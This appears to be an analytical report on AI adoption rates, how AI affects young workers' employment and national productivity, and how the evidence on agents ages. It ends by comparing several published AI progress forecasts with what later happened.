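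Estimates of AI adoption depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The share saying yes had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. When the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, the share jumped to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a sudden rise in adoption that is due to the change in wording.

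The figures since the change are comparable with each other, and they show the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029. Adoption may be faster, since recent use has slightly exceeded what firms expected. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

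These headline figures cover AI in general, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs agents all day. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use across the US workforce as widespread but shallow. The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and for over 40% of job tasks, but it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks.

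### Comparison with computers and the internet

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of US adults under 65 used generative AI less than three years after ChatGPT's release, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. The personal computer had reached about 20% of people after three years. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the personal computer took 20 years from its 1981 debut to reach most American homes, and the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

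The comparison somewhat favors AI, because computers were expensive and ChatGPT is free to try. It is also weak evidence about agents, because most of these people had not used them when they answered.

Early estimates of how quickly AI use will even out across regions have already changed a lot. In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use of its Claude models per person could be equal across US states in two to five years. With three more months of data, Anthropic (2026) raised this to five to nine years. Both estimates are still fast compared with the roughly 50 years that major technologies of the last century took to spread fully across the United States, but they extend a trend of six months or less over several years. The gap between countries grew slightly. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45%.

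### What people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude by task, place and way of working. It covers one company's users, who are more technical than the workforce as a whole, but it has details that surveys lack. In February 2026, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website and app. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier. Across all of Anthropic's samples so far, in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks.

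A task counts once it appears often enough in the data, even if nearly everyone in the occupation still does it without AI. The figure therefore does not mean that Claude does a quarter of the work in those occupations.

Anthropic also tracks "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task and Claude finishes it with little back-and-forth. Their share rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Automated use, a broader category that also includes tasks where the user mainly gives Claude feedback on errors or results, made up 45% of conversations in November. In 52% of conversations, people worked with Claude, for example by revising a draft together or asking it to explain something.

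Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of this use as automated in August 2025, though Anthropic reported a sharp fall by February. Part of the fall may be due to Claude Code, which by then made up much of this traffic and splits a programming job into many small requests.

These figures are shares of conversations, so a request to translate one paragraph counts as much as a request to build a website. They do not measure the share of working hours people have handed over to AI, which distinguishes a fast transition from a slow one.

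The latest edition of the index, published in June, instead rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from one to five. Anthropic (2026) found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median user of chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of conversation to produce a blog post or article, while the median Claude Code user wrote a single prompt. The gap remained when both groups used the same model. People could therefore hand over considerably more work by changing products, even if the models didn't improve.

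### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

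Nearly half of the gap comes from growth elsewhere, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in these occupations lost their jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the sample and by 4% in the most exposed group. Experienced workers did about as well in exposed occupations as in other jobs.

The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations opened because firms hired fewer young people into the most exposed ones, not because they dismissed more. Young people in highly exposed jobs also became less likely to leave them, and this drop was no smaller than the one among young people in jobs with little exposure. The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to help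 with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people learn from books than knowledge they gain through experience. A new accountant knows the rules, which a model can also supply, while a senior one also knows which client always forgets to report something. This explanation fits the results by age, but the study compared occupations and did not observe which firms used AI.

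### Interest rates and overhiring

A slowdown in hiring can produce much the same pattern without any AI. For example, a software company might have 1,000 employees, of whom 80 are aged 22 to 25. Each year 20 of them turn 26, 20 older employees leave, and the company hires 20 graduates. If it hires only 10 one year, its total staff falls by 1%, but the number of young employees falls by 12.5%.

The company might do this because it hired too many people during the pandemic boom, or because interest rates rose sharply from 2022 and made it more expensive to borrow and grow. Many exposed occupations, such as programming, are common in companies that depended on low interest rates, and rates began to rise in the same year that ChatGPT appeared. Exposed jobs also require a degree more often, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze hits that age group harder.

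Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows their estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms present in the data since 2018, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so they differ from the 19% gap.

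| Adjusted for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth compared with the least | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. The gap also kept widening well after rates had peaked, and it persists after excluding technology firms or computing occupations. Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate and leaves it compatible with zero. Demand for young graduates may have fallen for other reasons, or AI may mainly affect jobs that require degrees, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured.

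The overhiring explanation is harder to test. Exposed and other occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later fall is more than a correction of the boom. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom from 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so almost any change in hiring during 2022 must have had another cause.

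Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, do not claim that AI caused the gap. They report that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the choice of method. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the data are compatible with anything from a small part to most of it.

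### Evidence from other countries and from employers

The pattern is similar in France, where Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slowdown.

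*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, comes closer to measuring the effect of using AI. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies widely offered agents, and a study of employed people can miss those firms never hired.

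In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of American firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it, according to Tabarrok. But only about 18% of firms used AI at the time. If all the reported changes were at those firms, about one in eight of them had added staff because of AI and one in nine had cut staff.

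Interviews with heavier users match the payroll data. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, which is what people who expect a slow transition would predict.

Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, while junior roles made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Anthropic sells these agents and is growing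 quickly, so other firms may not see the same changes.

### What shows in national output

Building data centres counts as investment, so AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, before it makes anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that data-centre construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

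The construction boom adds little to GDP for its size because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company spends $100 on imported chips, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $100 of imports, so GDP stays the same. Only spending on American work and materials adds to GDP.

Firms' own reports also suggest small productivity gains so far. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

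A fast transition would roughly double output per hour in knowledge occupations, so these executives do not expect one. They could be wrong, since they answered before the release of today's best models. While firms reorganise, productivity could also be higher than they notice or statistics record, as the J-curve predicts.

### From faster tasks to national productivity

Trials that find gains of 25% or more on a task are compatible with national figures that barely move. A rough estimate of the national gain is

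national gain = gain on the task × share of working time × share of firms

If AI makes people 25% more productive during 10% of their working time, their firm produces 2.5% more. If half of firms use it this way, and they are typical in size and output, national output rises by 1.25%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of recessions, recoveries and revisions to the data.

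| Gain while using AI | Share of working time | Share of firms | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 50% | 1.25% |
| 25% | 3.75% (1.5 hours a week) | 69% | 0.65% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 40% | 50% | 5% |

The second row assumes that everyone at the 69% of firms that use AI uses it as much as the executives do. The result, 0.65%, is small enough for most managers to miss, even with a sizeable gain during each hour of use.

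Anthropic made a more detailed version of this calculation in January, using tasks people gave Claude in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The estimated time savings implied that widespread use would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. The figure fell to 1.2 points based on chat use and 1.0 based on business use after accounting for tasks Claude failed.

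The estimate falls again if the tasks in a job depend on each other, because the slow ones then limit the total, as they do in AI research. Faster lesson planning, for example, does not shorten a teacher's hours in the classroom. When Anthropic assumed that tasks only partly substitute for each other, its estimates fell to 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for business use.

Even the lower estimates are substantial, since one extra percentage point a year would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s. But they are far below the 19% a year that a fast transition would imply for knowledge occupations. Better models would raise them, and so would using existing models for more hours. If people at firms with AI used it for ten hours a week instead of 1.5, with the same gain per hour, the national gain in the table's second row would rise from 0.65% to 4.3%.

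## What so short a record can show, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Researchers are still mostly measuring old models, because companies replace a model within months and a trial usually takes a year or more to design, run and publish. Harrison and colleagues, who ran the Medly trial in English schools, call the wait for evidence "evaluation lag" and the changes to the product during that wait "intervention drift". Accurate results for the tested version can therefore be a poor guide to the version on sale.

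### How old the evidence is

The table dates eight of the main studies. The last column counts full months from release to 5 December 2026.

| Study | Tool or model | Released | Fieldwork | Published | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, limited preview | June 2021 | May–June 2022 | 2023 | 65 |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | June 2022 | 2022–2023 | 2025 | 53 |
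| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 | May–November 2023 | 2024 | 44 |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Autumn 2023 | 2024 | 44 |
| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Autumn 2023 | 2025 | 44 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 (3.7) | First half of 2025 | 2025 | 21 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | Early 2025 (Claude Code) | January–April 2026 | 2026 | About 21 |
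| METR, fixed research task | Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | February and June 2026 | 2026 | November 2026 | 10 and 5 |

The fieldwork on GPT-4 took place within about nine months of its release, so most of the delay came afterwards. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, compared with up to 27 hours for the best public models now.

None of the eight studies compares people randomly assigned a mature agent with people who had no AI. The first five tested assistants. The programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues had both a chat assistant and an early agent. Microsoft's study covers agents, but the engineers chose whether to use them. Everyone in METR's latest study had AI. METR attempted this comparison in its second trial, but many programmers refused to work without AI.

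### Why a 57-fold longer horizon does not mean a 57-fold gain

The tools of early 2025 are about 21 months old. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they have since grown by a factor of

2^(21/3.6) ≈ 57

The old productivity results can't be scaled up by the same factor of 57. A tool that saved 10% of a programmer's time cannot now save 570% of it. Becker and colleagues found that AI made programmers 19% slower, and multiplying that by 57 would imply that today's far better tools slow programmers down far more.

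A time horizon measures which tasks an agent can complete, so it can grow much faster than the time the agent saves. Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week, spending 10 on tasks that take less than an hour, 20 on tasks that take between one and 57 hours, and 10 on meetings and reviewing colleagues' code. An agent saves her half the time on any task within its horizon. With a one-hour horizon it saves 5 hours a week, and with a 57-hour horizon it saves 15. The 57-fold increase in the horizon triples her saving, and a further 57-fold increase would add nothing because none of her tasks takes longer than 57 hours.

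METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models more directly. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, then gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

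The two models came out about four months apart. At METR's latest rate, horizons grow about 2.2-fold in that time, so the gain in speed on this task nearly matched the growth in horizons. But the task suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time the script after every change and nobody has to approve the result. If such tasks filled a tenth of someone's week, the newer model would save 4.4% of the week. The study was also a pilot with a single task, and METR published it as a research note, with less review than its full reports get.

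Even people who expect rapid progress treat programmers' speed as a separate quantity. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project modelled the speed-up from AI by subtracting one and assuming the remainder, AI's contribution, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up at the time and a doubling every five months. Projecting this back 21 months gives a speed-up of 1.05. By these estimates, AI's contribution grew 18-fold over that period, while programmers became slightly less than twice as fast.

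Those estimates rely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a different kind of average.

### Are disappointing results just out of date?

People who expect a fast transition can reasonably discount a trial that found no benefit from a model nobody uses any more. METR's results for programmers moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, and Claude Code's effect on commits rose after a stronger model was released. The Danish study of pay and hours is also too old to show much about agents.

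Good results can go out of date too. Public projects that already used AI editors made more commits after adopting agents, but the increase disappeared within months. The average gain can also fall as a tool spreads, even if no individual user's gain shrinks. If the first 10% of a firm's staff to adopt an agent become 25% more productive and the next 40% become 5% more productive, the average gain among users falls from 25% to 9%.

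There is always a newer model, so no trial can contradict someone who dismisses every disappointing result because it came from an old one. Similarly, someone who expects slow change can answer any sign of rapid change by saying that the real transition takes decades. Either side can avoid this problem by predicting a specific result in advance. For example, someone who thinks better models will soon remove the bottleneck in software could predict that agents will raise releases by 50% in data from early 2027, and accept a figure of 20% as evidence against that view.

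METR's fixed task makes such predictions easier to test, because researchers can give the same task to new participants whenever a model comes out. Every participant can use some AI, so programmers have less reason to refuse to take part. But the method only compares models with each other, so it cannot measure how people would do without AI.

Harrison and colleagues propose something similar for schools, where short randomised trials would be repeated with new classes and new versions of the software. The first trial would give a provisional answer, later ones would test whether it holds, and researchers would eventually combine the results. They would also record which version each trial tested and how teachers used it. Short trials cannot show whether a gain lasts, so researchers also have to keep following the same people.

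In the earlier illustration, agents now do 2% of knowledge work with little supervision. That share would reach about 4.4% after a year on the fast path and 2.4% on the slow one, so one more year of good data could be enough to tell the two paths apart. But no one measures that share. The surveys instead count people and firms that use AI at all.

### Which findings are likely to last

Harrison and colleagues write that models and screens change quickly, functions such as feedback on mistakes change more slowly, and the aim of getting students to recall and reason hardly changes. The same distinction helps with other kinds of work.

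Findings about how people use AI should go out of date slowly, because better models alone are unlikely to stop students copying answers, programmers misjudging their own speed or reviewers approving requests unread. But these findings could become less important. For example, if agents become reliable enough that firms stop asking people to approve each step, it will no longer matter much how well people review them.

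Figures that describe a model go out of date quickly. GPT-4's accuracy on the Turkish practice problems is no guide to current models, and neither are old prices, error rates or time horizons.

The Kenyan result is a mixture. How owners choose among suggestions may not change soon, but the quality of the suggestions probably has.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts are another way to learn from a short record, because people wrote them down before they knew the outcome. Around the start of 2025, 421 people filled in a survey about how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with what happened.

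| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (an expert solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
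| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated the score on a fifth benchmark, a version of SWE-bench, by seven points. They predicted test scores quite well but AI's effects on the world badly, overestimating some and underestimating others. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group underestimated revenue by almost half.

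Part of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The growth in revenue counts against the view that AI gets better at tests long before anyone finds it useful. But revenue measures what customers spend, and would include spending by firms that gain nothing from agents.

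Epoch AI also found that people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the next twenty years.

Company leaders' forecasts were less accurate. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), in early 2025 Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans that year, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI to enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026. Amodei's forecast now looks more premature than wrong, at least for AI companies, since AI was writing most of Google's production code by October.

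Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade. The scorecard states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few forecasts do.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming in 2027 and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score in mid-2025 on the version of the SWE-bench coding test used in the forecast was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the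 predicted $18 billion. The scenario also correctly predicted that office agents would at first struggle to find users while coding agents did well.

The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power, while a simple average over the individual predictions gives 75%.

Their own forecasts have moved later and then earlier. Even in 2025, most of them expected slower progress than the scenario described, and Eli Lifland's median for superhuman coding was 2030. By early 2026 their forecasts had moved even later. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early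 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also noted that the scenario had clearly been wrong on one point, because China had not merged its AI projects. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

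The scenario's model looks much too fast on time horizons. At its pace, agents would finish three-week programming tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's past ratios suggest an 80% horizon of two to seven hours for the best public models, which is 17 to 60 times shorter. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, closing that gap would take more than a year. Unreleased models may be closer. But if horizons are this short, either the scenario is wrong about how they relate to the pace of research, or METR's estimate that AI has nearly doubled that pace is too high.

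Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but medians that move by a year and a half in three months give little support to any particular date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several people who shortened their forecasts after the METR report, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that many sceptics remain. Those who changed their minds were responding to the same document, so their number adds little extra evidence.

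### Cotra's forecast and its correction

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above roughly 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

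Cotra's January forecast now looks better than her correction. METR's November figure is up to 27 hours, three hours above her original median. METR used new and harder tasks, so this figure may be lower than the old tasks would have given, and Cotra had warned that METR might be unable to measure horizons that long. But METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which prompted the correction, was also very uncertain. Following METR's new trend back from 27 hours gives about five hours for February, so Cotra may have reacted to a measurement that was too high.

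Others have made the opposite mistake of overestimating progress, and then changed direction. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought horizons to eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later predicted horizons of *years to decades* by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted horizons of only hours or days at 90% reliability. METR's 27-hour figure covers a broader mix of tasks, so it doesn't show whether that prediction was right.

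### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

Andrej Karpathy's best-known forecast is much slower. In October 2025, when companies were calling 2025 the year of agents, he said this would be the decade of agents. Asked about the bottlenecks, he replied, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the forecast behind *AI 2027* but expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the scenario's authors moved towards the company's view during 2025, but two of them moved back in early 2026.

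Fourteen months is too short a time to refute a forecast that runs to about 2035, but progress on one of the weaknesses Karpathy named, using a computer, is easier to check. The best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. Much of that rise came before he spoke, so he presumably knew about it and thought such tests left out most of the difficulty. Another weakness he named, learning on the job, is still unsolved. If agents do half of all knowledge work by the end of 2030, the date Karpathy forecast will have been about five years too late.
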